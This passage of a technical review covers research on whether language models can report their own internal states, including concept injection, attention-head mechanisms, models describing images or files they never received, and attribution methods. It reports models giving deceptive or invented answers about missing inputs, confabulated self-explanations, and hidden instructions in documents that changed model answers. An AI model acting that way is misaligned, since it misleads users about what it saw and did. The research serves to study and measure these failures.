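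Researchers should score detection and identification separately. For detection, they need the false-alarm rate on sham trials, where nothing is injected. For identification, they could show the model the injected concept and three others, and ask which was injected. But the injected vector would make the model more likely to choose that concept's word anyway, so they should also ask which of the four words a stranger would pick. If the model chooses the injected word equally often in both cases, its choice provides little evidence that it can identify its own state.

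### Questions that disturb the state they ask about

If the injected vector is still active while the model reads "Do you detect an injected thought?", it can change how the model reads the question, so the model may in effect be answering a slightly different one. Ferrara calls this *probe-encoding perturbation*. Stopping the injection before the question begins removes this problem, because any trace must then come from the earlier tokens. Ferrara tried both timings and found no detection with either, but the early comparison on his two main models had only 10 or 12 pairs for each timing.

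Asking a model to rate a state from 0 to 9 also adds activity about numbers and scales, which could displace the state being rated. In the line-length experiment, a question about length brought numbers into the J-space, which gives some reason for concern. A low rating might then mean either that the state was weak or that it had faded by the time the model chose a number.

Researchers could tell these apart by measuring how strongly the activity points along the injected vector just before the rating question and again at its last token. They would then do the same with a neutral question of equal length. If the activity along the vector weakened more with the rating question, asking that question would account for part of the result.

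### Gate heads and router heads

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues looked for the path from an injected concept to the model's report in three open models with 4 to 12 billion weights. Each prompt contained ten labelled tokens, and the researchers injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with the label of the altered token or "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't pick up clues from its own text and no other model had to judge the reply.

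Averaged over six sets of labels, the models identified the right position on 44–66% of injection trials, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten positions. The 300 concepts tested were those that had worked best in earlier trials, so accuracy on ordinary concepts would be lower. False alarm rates varied widely. With no injection, Llama-3.1-8B named a position on 37% of trials on average, and on 87% with one set of shuffled digits.

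Zou and colleagues then used activation patching to find the attention heads responsible. In each model, replacing the outputs of a group of 32 middle-layer heads, which they call *gate heads*, changed whether the model reported a position at all. One or two heads in a later layer, the *router heads*, influenced which position it named. After an injection, the router heads attended more to the token just after the altered one.

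The researchers then patched outputs from both groups of heads into a run without an injection. The gate-head outputs came from a run with an injection at, for example, token 3, and the router-head outputs came from a run with an injection at token 7. The models named the router heads' position on 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' position on 3–5%. When the researchers restored the gate heads' normal outputs during an injected run, the models mostly stopped naming positions, even when the router heads still had the information.

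This is one way a model can encode a change and still answer "none", since the information can reach the later layers while the gate heads keep the answer fixed. Qwen2.5-7B's constant "no change" answers in Ferrara's experiment might have a similar cause, but nobody has tested that. The earlier *Mechanisms of introspective awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) also described a gate. According to Zou and colleagues' summary, some internal features produce the default "no", and evidence of an injection suppresses them.

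Zou and colleagues also asked why models report some concepts better than others. An injection changes the key vectors that a gate head compares with its query. The match score therefore changes by

change in score = [(change in key) · query + (old key) · (change in query)] / √d,

where d is the number of dimensions in the head. The largest component of the key change was only 8–22% bigger for concepts that the models located well. But the query picked up that component 20–80% more strongly. So a concept can have nearly as large an effect inside the model and still go unreported because the gate heads' queries don't match it well. That may be why some concepts escaped Opus 4.1 at strengths where it noticed others.

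These experiments answer some of the criticisms. A general push towards "yes" would not help a model name the right one of ten tokens. Random vectors of the same size left accuracy below chance, so the models weren't responding to size alone. In another control, the researchers wrote the concept words into the prompt at the ten positions without injecting anything. The models rarely located them, so writing a concept in the text didn't have the same effect as injecting it into the activity.

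This control is milder than the gaslight condition because an ordinary word in a list isn't very strange. The models also never had to decide whether the prompt or their activity had been changed. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be introspection if the report depends on an internal change and doesn't just turn the injected concept into an answer.

Whether that reply succeeds depends on what introspection means. The experiments show a causal path from the altered activity to the report, but not that any part of the model represents the fact that the model's state changed, which Singh and colleagues require. The router heads may be doing the same sort of lookup as the head that found a passage's position in *Roger Ackroyd*. Testing the gate heads on other oddities, such as a misspelt token or a word in the wrong language, would help. If they responded in the same way,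 they would look more like general anomaly detectors than monitors of the model's own activity.

### Why Claude and the open models gave different results

Model size may explain some of the difference between Lindsey's results and Ferrara's, but it can't explain all of it. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models Lindsey tested, while Ferrara's largest had about 15 billion weights. However, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic pattern, and Zou and colleagues got positive results from models as small as four billion weights. Among Claude models other than Opus 4 and 4.1, capability and detection weren't closely related either.

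The kind of change probably matters more. Lindsey mostly injected concepts, as did Zou and colleagues, and both got much weaker results with random vectors. Ferrara's changes did not correspond to any concept. If detection relies on attention heads that respond to particular directions, as Zou and colleagues found, a model may fail to report a change in some other direction even when a probe can find it easily.

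The studies with positive results also searched for conditions that worked. Lindsey reported results for the best layer and strength, and detection in Opus 4.1 fell at layers further from the best one. Ferrara's main test used layer 16 in every model, which is two thirds of the way through the smallest model and one third through the deepest. He varied the layer from 8 to 31 in three of the models and still found nothing. So the choice of layer alone doesn't explain his result, but he didn't search layers, strengths and concepts together.

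Training affects how willing a model is to answer "yes". Lindsey tested versions of Claude that had not yet been trained as assistants, and they had high false-alarm rates and showed no net ability to detect injections. Versions trained to avoid refusals sometimes detected more injections than the released versions but could also give many more false alarms. A study of one released model therefore measures the combined effect of its trained habits and any access it has to its own states.

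The best way to settle this would be to run both protocols on the same open models. Researchers would inject meaningful concepts, random vectors and Ferrara's changes, match them for their effect on the output, and use both prompts. They would choose the layer and strength using one set of concepts and test the models on another.

### From imposed changes to ordinary processing

An injected concept such as "dust" is deliberately unrelated to the question about injected thoughts, which gives the model a mismatch to detect. There is no such mismatch when a model uses clause 14 to answer a question about June, so a model that detected every injection might still be unable to say which clause it had relied on. Failing to notice an injection also doesn't show that a model can't report ordinary states, because training gave it no reason to learn to detect injections.

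One of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to ordinary use. He gave the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and supplied an unrelated answer, such as "bread", as if the model had written it. Asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. But if he had injected a representation of "bread" into its internal activity while it read the sentence, the model more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. Injecting a different word didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the answer.

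The model seems to check its answer against earlier activity, which could be useful when someone else has written part of its response. Alternatively, injecting "bread" into the sentence may make the model treat the sentence as related to bread. It could then work out afresh that "bread" was a reasonable answer, without consulting any record of what it had intended. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, but this doesn't rule out a change in how the model interprets the sentence.

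Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied reports about something a model had learned. In this work, published in October 2026, they trained Qwen3 models to make choices for invented characters. One was Gregor Samsa, choosing between washing machines that differed in noise, price and three other features. A hidden formula determined the right choice:

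score = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅,

where each x is a feature on a scale from 0 to 1 and each p says how much the character cares about it. The training data contained only choices and never stated the p's. The researchers estimated the weights that the model was actually using from its choices, then asked it in a separate session to state them.

In an early copy of the 32-billion-parameter model, the preference weights behind the model's choices correlated 0.82 with the hidden weights, but only 0.25 with the weights the model reported. In a later copy, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The reports became much more accurate without any training on reports. The characters' preferences were random, so the model couldn't get them right by guessing what people usually want in a washing machine.

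Where the information is located in the model seems to matter. When the researchers removed the effects of training one layer after another, the later copy lost its preferences five or six layers sooner than the early copy. In a smaller model, training only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers led to more accurate reports than training all of them. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if the preference becomes available before the layers that put things into words.

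They then looked inside the model for a sign of accurate reporting. For each of 32 new characters, they trained one model that reported its preferences accurately and one that didn't, although both chose well. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, and measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, choosing and reporting both relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate models, reporting still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49.

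This is better evidence about ordinary processing than detecting an injection, because the model reports something it uses to make decisions. But the researchers built all the accurate models on the later copy and all the inaccurate ones on the early copy, so the difference in similarity could come from some other difference between the copies. A stronger test would check whether similarity still predicts which reports are accurate when all the models are built on the same copy.

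## Reports of things that were not in the input

Most of the tests so far have looked for information that a model processed but didn't report. A model can also make the opposite error and describe something it never received. If a supply contract silently fails to upload, a model may still explain the notice period, and may even be right if the contract gives the usual thirty days.

### Missing images and files

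In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They wrote 200 questions about images, such as what kind of fracture an X-ray showed, and sent them without any image. All the leading models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered as if they could see an image more than 60% of the time on average. A routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them. Another model judged the replies and checked only whether they mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, so a confident answer would have counted even if it described nothing in an image.

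Training can reduce this behaviour. In its GPT-5 system card, a safety report published in August 2025, OpenAI described training gpt-5-thinking on tasks with missing inputs and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't do them. When OpenAI removed all the images from a set of questions about charts, gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive answers 9% of the time, compared with 87% for the older model o3. When the models' web-browsing tool was broken, the rates were 11% and 61%. The 9% is far below the rates that Asadi and colleagues found, but the questions, settings and scoring all differed.

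The required answer format also matters. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking answered questions about missing images more often than earlier models did, partly because some prompts allowed only an integer as the answer.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) directly tested the effect of response format. One set of prompts showed a social-media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of the replies. GPT-5.5 invented a public reaction in one of 40 trials when it answered in prose, and in all 40 when it had to fill in a form with a required field for the public's mood. Adding "insufficient evidence" to the field's permitted values reduced this to zero.

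A form like this forces a choice with no correct option. GPT-5.5 also had to fill in forms about customer calls that nobody had transcribed. It invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials but never a quotation, because the quotation field let it write that none was available. When Usman supplied the transcripts, it filled in every field correctly. All nine small open models usually invented an answer even when the form let them say the information was unavailable. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the required format every time to explain that it lacked the replies.

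Before a model reads an office file, a program called an extractor converts the file to plain text, and the user may not know if anything is left out. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes a manual that gave a pressure limit outside its main text. The extractor read only the main text, so the model never received the limit, and its summary gave no sign of the gap. Extractors can also pass on text that the user can't see, such as a hidden false claim that a company holds an information-security certification. A model that reports the certification is describing its input accurately, even though the visible document doesn't support the report. Researchers therefore need to save the exact text that reached the model, as they would to interpret Chauvet's delayed word-list scores.

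Partial documents cause a similar problem. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) gave models reference material that covered only some parts of a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Adding a sentence that instructed them to stay within the material cut these rates to 0% and 6%. So the models could mostly distinguish the covered parts from the uncovered ones, but didn't act on this without the instruction.

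### Subtracting the score without the input

A made-up description is hardest to notice when the answer is correct. Asadi and colleagues gave models three standard sets of multiple-choice questions about images, with and without the images. The table gives results for two of the models, calculated from the study's counts.

| Questions | Model | With images | Without images | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
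| Microscopy (MicroVQA) | GPT-5.1 | 62% | 44% | 18 |
| Microscopy (MicroVQA) | Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 32% | 37 |
| Medicine (MedXpertQA) | GPT-5.1 | 66% | 44% | 22 |
| Medicine (MedXpertQA) | Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 38% | 40 |
| Academic subjects (MMMU-Pro) | GPT-5.1 | 76% | 48% | 28 |
| Academic subjects (MMMU-Pro) | Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 45% | 36 |

Random guessing would score 20–25%. Asadi and colleagues say that every model's score without the images was larger than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro's microscopy and medicine results don't fit that claim, although the counts may come from a separate run. Still, the models answered many questions correctly from the text alone.

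Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions of the same kind, it beat all the large vision models they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions revealed many answers, much as the dates in WikiMIA let classifiers identify training text without using the language model.

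Every report test therefore needs a control run with the same questions and no input. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly with a document and 55% without it. Let a be the share it gets right both times, b the share it gets right only with the document, and c the share it gets right only without it. Then

a + b = 0.70,

a + c = 0.55,

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

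b − c = 0.15.

The document raised accuracy by 15 points, to 70%. The model could have answered most of those questions without reading it, so the 70% doesn't measure how much of the document the model understood. If the document never made a right answer wrong (c = 0), it corrected the model's answers on 15% of questions (b = 15%). If it also misled the model on 5% of questions, it corrected 20%. With only 100 questions, the gain has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, even if c is zero.

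The control also doesn't show that the model ignored the document when it answered the other 55% correctly. It may have found those answers in the document, even if it would have guessed them without it.

How the researcher removes the input can change the result. In most categories, GPT-5.1 scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. A researcher who announced the removal would get a lower baseline and a larger gain. Refusals can also lower the baseline, so researchers should report them separately. If the model in the example declined every question without the document, its baseline would be 0% and its gain 70 points, even if it could have guessed 55% of the answers.

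They should also try replacing the right document with a wrong one of the same kind. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) did this with images in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, asking each question with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and an image of another kind. Before extra training, the models treated 45–88% of the black and wrong images as if they showed what the question asked about. Training the models to decline these questions cut this to 3–18%. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the same kind, which a test with only black images would have missed. The training also made one model decline 3.5–25% of questions with the right image, depending on the run.

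Ahmed and colleagues explain why ordinary training does little to prevent these errors. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher average loss than the best model that uses it, by

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. If "yes" is correct for 90% of the questions of some kind, the uncertainty without the image is only 0.47 bits. Using the image perfectly can't lower the loss by more than that. If half the answers were "yes", it could lower the loss by a full bit. Ahmed and colleagues add that the training data contains no questions with missing or mismatched images, so nothing penalises the model for answering them.

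Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter remedy, which is to discard every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed about three quarters of the questions in each set. However, chance alone would remove many of them. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

of the questions. The method also keeps questions on which the models guess wrong, so a model that keeps ignoring the images will do especially badly on them. With images, GPT-5.1 scored only 15% on the remaining microscopy questions, which is worse than chance. Subtracting the baseline avoids this selection.

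### Details nobody could guess

Suppose the model finds the answer in the document for a share r of the questions, and otherwise does as well as it would without the document. If its accuracy without the document is g, then

accuracy with the document = r + (1 − r)g,

so

r = (accuracy with the document − g) / (1 − g).

In the example, r is 0.15/0.45, or one third. But when g is high, a small error in g can change this estimate considerably. If the true baseline were 60% instead of 55%, r would fall to one quarter.

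A researcher can bring g close to zero by adding invented details that are hard to guess. For each trial, they might set the contract's notice period to a random whole number from 11 to 90. Without the contract, a model would be right about once in 80 trials. If it were right 70% of the time with the contract, r would be just under 70%, so the model would have found the notice period in the contract in about 70% of the trials. This needle-in-a-haystack test doesn't show whether the model processed the rest of the contract.

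The researcher has to choose the details in advance, because a model can invent precise details. Asked for the number on a licence plate in a missing image, Gemini 3 Pro gave "BYR 3342" and said it was from Texas. Asked about a missing tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The detail in these answers is not evidence that any of the models received an image.

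Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, suggest that a model might produce such answers either from patterns in the question or by building a false image internally and answering as if it were seeing it. To look for signs of this when the model did have an image, they labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. Linear probes of the residual stream distinguished these answers from ones where the model had said it needed the image, with 57–75% accuracy on matched pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. But a model can use an image and reach the same answer it would have guessed, so the label doesn't prove that the image went unused. They leave causal tests of the two explanations to later work.

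### Seen in the picture or injected

People sometimes remember something they imagined as something they saw. Psychologists call the ability to tell the two apart *reality monitoring*. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in six vision-language models by combining concept injection with pictures. They told each model that a researcher might inject a thought, which would be separate from the picture. They then asked it to name the main object it saw, say whether a thought had been injected, and name the thought. A fully correct report named the injected concept as a thought and not as something visible.

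Gemma 3 27B was the only model that clearly succeeded. Given a plain grey picture, it gave a fully correct report on 34.7% of injection trials, and reported an injection on only 3 of 972 trials without one. When the researchers injected the same vectors but asked only for the first word that came to mind, it named the concept just 3.3% of the time.

Even so, Gemma reported the injected concept as visible in the grey picture on 22.7% of trials. The rate was 0% at half the strength and 51% at twice the strength. Another model, LLaVA, reported the concept as visible on 48.7% of trials at its main setting.

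The researchers also injected visual versions of the concepts at the tokens that represent the picture. When they did this at layer 21, Gemma reported the concept as visible on 47% of trials and never as an injected thought. When they injected random vectors four times as strong at the same tokens, Gemma reported an injection on 46% of trials. So Gemma could report some disturbances there, but when it reported a meaningful concept, it usually described it as part of the picture.

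Putting a real object in the picture reduced correct reports of injected thoughts from 34.7% to 2.7%. To find where in the model this happened, the researchers used a form of activation patching, in which they replaced the activity at all 256 picture tokens with activity from the grey picture, from a chosen layer onwards. Correct reports returned to about 33% when the replacement started at layer 5 or 15, but stayed below 3% when it started at layer 25 or later. In those later-layer tests, the model reported the concept as visible on 69–77% of trials.

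By layer 25, information from the picture had evidently reached the text tokens and could still affect the answer. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues suggest that the model had registered that there was a picture with something in it, and that the injected concept then supplied the content. They didn't find a separate representation of an object's presence, so this remains a hypothesis.

The wording of the form also changed the results. When it asked about an injection before asking about the picture, Gemma never reported an injection. The researchers then found a direction at layer 45 that separated trials leaning towards "yes" from those leaning towards "no", and added it while the model answered. Gemma then reported an injection on 80% of trials and gave a fully correct report on 38.7%. Making "yes" more likely doesn't indicate whether the concept was a dog or a pizza, so the model must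 already have encoded the concept. Adding the direction allowed the model to report it, much as the gate heads that Zou and colleagues found can permit or block a report.

The same push failed with a prompt adapted from Lindsey's. Gemma reported an injection on 39% of trials, but its report was fully correct on only 2.7%, and on 49% it still named the concept as something visible in the picture. The researchers conclude that the model had attributed the concept to the picture in this case, and that making it say "yes" didn't change that.

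The order of the questions is another possible explanation. In the first prompt, the model named the thought before the visible object. In the second, it named the visible object first, so the concept could appear in that answer before the model reached the question about injection. If it did, the response could not count as fully correct. Using the second introduction with the injection question first would separate the two explanations.

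The evidence that the push restored detection is also weak. Under the first prompt, the push caused one false alarm on 12 neutral pictures without an injection. That gives a d-prime of about 2.2, but the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 38%, which would lower d-prime to about 1.1. With the researchers' standard prompt, the same push caused false alarms on 83% of trials.

Pictures could also cause false reports of injected thoughts. With one reworded prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects when nobody had injected anything, such as "temptation" for a picture of an apple.

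In the last experiment, the prompt didn't mention thoughts. The researchers injected the concept of an object that was missing from real photographs and asked for a one-sentence caption. When they injected it at the picture tokens, 87% of captions mentioned the missing object, up from none before the injection. But when they asked directly whether the object was there, the share of "yes" answers rose only from 7% to 12–19%, and injecting random vectors or unrelated concepts had a similar effect. Someone who asked only the yes-or-no question would have missed nearly all of the errors in the captions.

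## Attribution methods compared with asking the model

Researchers can ask a model what it based an answer on, or they can use *attribution*, which traces the answer back to its causes in parts of the model, sentences in the prompt or texts in the training data. A simple addition problem shows how far the results of attribution can differ from the model's own account.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

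In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When asked how it got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found a different one in the model's internal activity.

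One path estimates the size of the sum. Some of the model's internal *features*, which are patterns of activity that often match a recognisable idea, respond to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and they activate a feature for sums near 92.

Another path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "lookup" feature for that pair, which then activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Like many people, the model has memorised the addition table for single digits.

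The two results together determine the sum, since 95 is the only number within 5 of 92 that ends in 5. The model doesn't have to carry a digit, because the estimate doesn't depend on the result of 6 + 9. The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision.

The lookup feature is also active in texts that contain no sums. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

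### Building and testing the attribution graph

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer usually has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token position separately. Its units are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe training a substitute for the MLPs. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million units, called features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. The researchers label a feature by looking at texts that activate it. For arithmetic, they checked all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

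The model with the substitute in place is called the *replacement model*. For each prompt, the researchers copy the attention weights from the original run and add a correction wherever the substitute's output is wrong. The corrected version then gives exactly the original output for that prompt. The direct effect of feature s on a later feature t is

effect(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t),

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s → t) is the strength of the connection. The *attribution graph* shows these effects as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of them, so a program removes the parts that have little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten, at a cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

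Because the graph describes the replacement model, the team tested the graph by changing features in Claude itself. When they reversed the activity of the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path shut down and the estimate stayed mostly intact. The answer changed to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last column. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 in that column would give 92, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits.

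The answer of 98 doesn't rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. Better evidence against carrying is that the estimate remained when the last-digit path shut down. A sharper test would replace the lookup feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 2 + 2. A model that carried would then answer 84, because 2 + 2 produces no carry, while a model that combined a last digit of 4 with a separate estimate near 92 would answer 94.

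### What the graph leaves out

The sum was among the roughly one quarter of prompts they tried for which Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight. They say that even these graphs captured only a small part of what the model does.

The graph leaves out some of the computation because the substitute is imperfect. Its reconstruction error for Haiku was about 22%. In a smaller test model, the substitute without corrections predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, on prompts chosen to exclude very easy predictions. The corrections appear in the graph as *error nodes*, which affect other parts of the graph but are themselves unexplained. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

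The replacement model may also produce the same output as the original model through a different mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over more layers.

The graph also takes the attention weights as given, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. The researchers asked Claude when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to the tokens that followed "(B)" but omitted the step where the model recognised 1945 as correct. A graph for the supply contract might show "nineteen" reaching the answer about June without showing why the model attended to clause 14.

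These limits matter less for the sum, because experiments that changed the original model supported the main paths. The evidence from the model's report is weaker, because the model gave only one reply and could have taken the question as a request for a good way to add the numbers. Asking it to choose between descriptions of the two methods would be a fairer test. But later models may have been trained on text about this experiment, so a correct choice by one of them wouldn't show that it had access to its own computation.

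Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. If so, the explanation should rely little on the features that produced 95. Researchers could check this by tracing both 95 and the word "carried" back through the model.

Atkinson and colleagues compared choosing and reporting in this way in the models that picked washing machines. Their test doesn't require anyone to read the report.

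### Deleting sentences from the prompt

Researchers can attribute an answer to parts of the prompt without looking inside the model. The simplest way is to delete one sentence at a time and measure how much less probable the answer becomes. This is the reverse of the paired-prompt test, which adds a hint.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete random sets of sentences instead. For each shortened prompt, they calculate the probability p that the model would give its original answer, and convert it to log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)], which have no upper or lower limit. They then fit the equation

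log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d,

where v is 1 for a sentence they kept and 0 for one they deleted. The weight w is the sentence's score. The fitting method, called LASSO, sets most weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. For an answer based on a 98-sentence text about Antarctica, 32 shortened prompts were enough to identify the two sentences that mattered.

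These scores differ from the citations that many models write. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that *support* a statement from sources that *caused* the model to make it. If a model misreads clause 14 and gives the wrong notice period, nothing in the contract supports the answer, but deletion should still identify clause 14 as its cause. If the model ignored the contract and answered "thirty days" from general knowledge, no sentence in the contract should get a high score. A model that answers first and then searches the contract for a clause to cite may give a good citation that doesn't show what it used to produce the answer.

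Attribution can also make it easier to question a model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues showed Llama-3-8B only the sentences that attribution scored highest and asked whether they supported its earlier answer. The model distinguished its correct answers from its wrong ones much better this way than when it saw the whole text. In another experiment, they hid instructions in the text that changed the model's answer. Attribution ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time, although a single sentence with such a strong effect is easy to find.

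### Two sentences that say the same thing

Suppose a short contract has three sentences. Sentence A, in a summary, says that the buyer may cancel on nineteen days' notice. Sentence B, in clause 14, repeats this. Sentence C is about delivery. The model answers "nineteen days". The probability of this answer is 0.9 if the contract contains A, B or both, and 0.05 if it contains neither. Deleting C does not change these probabilities.

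| Sentence A | Sentence B | Probability of "nineteen days" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Deleted | Kept | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Kept | Deleted | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Deleted | Deleted | 0.05 | −2.94 |

Deleting one sentence at a time gives all three sentences a score of zero. The notice period then looks as irrelevant as the delivery terms, even if the model encoded both A and B and a probe could find "nineteen" at either.

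Random deletion does better because it sometimes removes A and B together. If every combination is equally common, the weight for A is the average log-odds with A minus the average without it:

w(A) = 2.20 − (2.20 − 2.94)/2 = 2.57.

B gets the same weight as A and C gets zero, though LASSO would shrink the weights slightly. The equal weights don't show whether the model took the number from A, from B or from both. Changing B to "ninety" and leaving A unchanged would show which one the model follows when they conflict.

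The credit each copy gets shrinks quickly as the number of copies grows. If five sentences gave the notice period, each would get a weight of only 0.32. There is also a 36% chance that 32 random deletions would never remove all five together, in which case the period would seem not to matter.

The answer itself can act as another copy. When the researchers attribute the second sentence of an answer, they keep the first sentence in place. If the first sentence already contains "nineteen days", the model can copy the number from there, and clause 14 may get no credit for the second sentence.

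Deletion can also give a high score to text that did not inform the answer. If deleting a heading leads the model to write "19 days" instead of an equivalent phrase, the probability of the original wording falls although the meaning is the same. Deleting a sentence may also leave a pronoun in the next one with nothing to refer to. In these cases, a high score shows that the deleted text affected the answer, but not that the model used the information in that text to answer the question.

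### Attention weights and gradients

Running a model dozens of times on shortened prompts takes a lot of compute, whereas the attention weights are available from the original run. They seem to show which parts of the prompt the model used, and many researchers have used them as explanations.

But a large attention weight on clause 14 shows only that a head copied something from that position. Later layers may not use it. The copied information may also have come from a different sentence, because a token's representation can include information from earlier tokens. Lindsey and colleagues found that their model often stored important information at full stops and line breaks, so a head that appears to attend to punctuation may be retrieving the content of a whole sentence.

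*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a 2019 study in which Jain and Wallace found that attention weights matched other measures of importance poorly. They could often change the weights substantially without much effect on the output. In the ContextCite experiments, attention averaged over all heads did nearly as well as deletion for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini.

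*Gradients* measure how much the answer's probability would change if the vector representing a token changed very slightly. Like deleting one sentence at a time, this can miss a sentence when both A and B are present, because a small change to one may have no effect if the other is sufficient. Many methods also use only the size of the gradient, so they treat a token that makes the answer less probable the same as one that makes it more probable.

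One remedy, called *integrated gradients*, is to start with the information absent, add it gradually and sum the gradients along the way. Suppose the log-odds rise in proportion to the total amount of A and B until that total equals one full sentence, then level off. Adding A and B together at the same rate then gives each a score of 2.57, as random deletion did. Atkinson and colleagues used integrated gradients to score the weights in their models.

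Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared deletion, gradients and attention on the same answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using 400 examples from each of four datasets. They also tested a new method, AT2, which learns how much to trust each attention head. A source's score is the weighted sum

score = Σ θ(h) · attention(h),

where attention(h) is how much head h attended to the source while the model wrote the answer. The researchers chose the values of θ so that the scores would predict the effects of deletion on 2,000 training examples.

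AT2 consistently beat gradients and averaged attention, and did about as well as deletion did when it used many shortened prompts. In one example, the model had to read a report of an American football game and give the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. AT2 and deletion both gave high scores to the relevant distances, while averaged attention gave its highest score to an apparently arbitrary token. Once trained, AT2 takes less than half as long as running the model once on the prompt, although training it takes about 64,000 runs of the model.

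Some attention heads indicate what the model used, but averaging them with all the others hides this. The researchers judged every method by how well it predicted the effects of deletion, which is what they had trained AT2 to do. The comparison therefore shows that AT2 is a good shortcut for estimating those effects, but not that deletion correctly identifies what the model used when sentences repeat each other.

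### Influence functions

One could measure how much a training text contributed to an answer by retraining the model without that text. LiRA, the membership attack that requires the most computation, works in a similar way. *Influence functions* estimate the result of retraining from the finished model.

Each text has a loss, L, and the gradient ∇L(text) says how that loss would change if each of the model's weights increased slightly. The answer has a loss too. If giving the training text slightly more importance would move the weights in a direction that lowers the answer's loss, the text has a positive influence:

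influence(text, answer) = ∇L(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(text).

H describes how sharply the total training loss curves as the weights change. The superscript T means the formula multiplies matching entries and adds the results. H⁻¹ reduces the contribution of steeply curved directions, where moving the weights would sharply increase the loss on the rest of the training data.

Suppose a model has only two weights. The answer's gradient is (2, 1), the text's is (1, −1), and the loss curves four times as sharply for the first weight as for the second. The influence is

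(2 × 1)/4 + (1 × −1)/1 = −0.5.

Giving this text more importance would make the answer less probable. Without H, the result would be 2 − 1 = 1, which has the wrong sign.

For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that the change in importance is small and that training has reached a minimum of the total loss, which large language models usually don't reach exactly.

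A text that the model has memorised perfectly can get a score near zero, because its loss is so low that its gradient is tiny. A high score doesn't prove exposure, because the formula gives a score for any text, including one that the developers never used. The score therefore can't replace a membership test.

A training text can also influence an answer without resembling it, because the formula only compares effects on the weights. A person looking for the answer's source would instead search for texts on the same subject.

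### Number lists that pass on a preference

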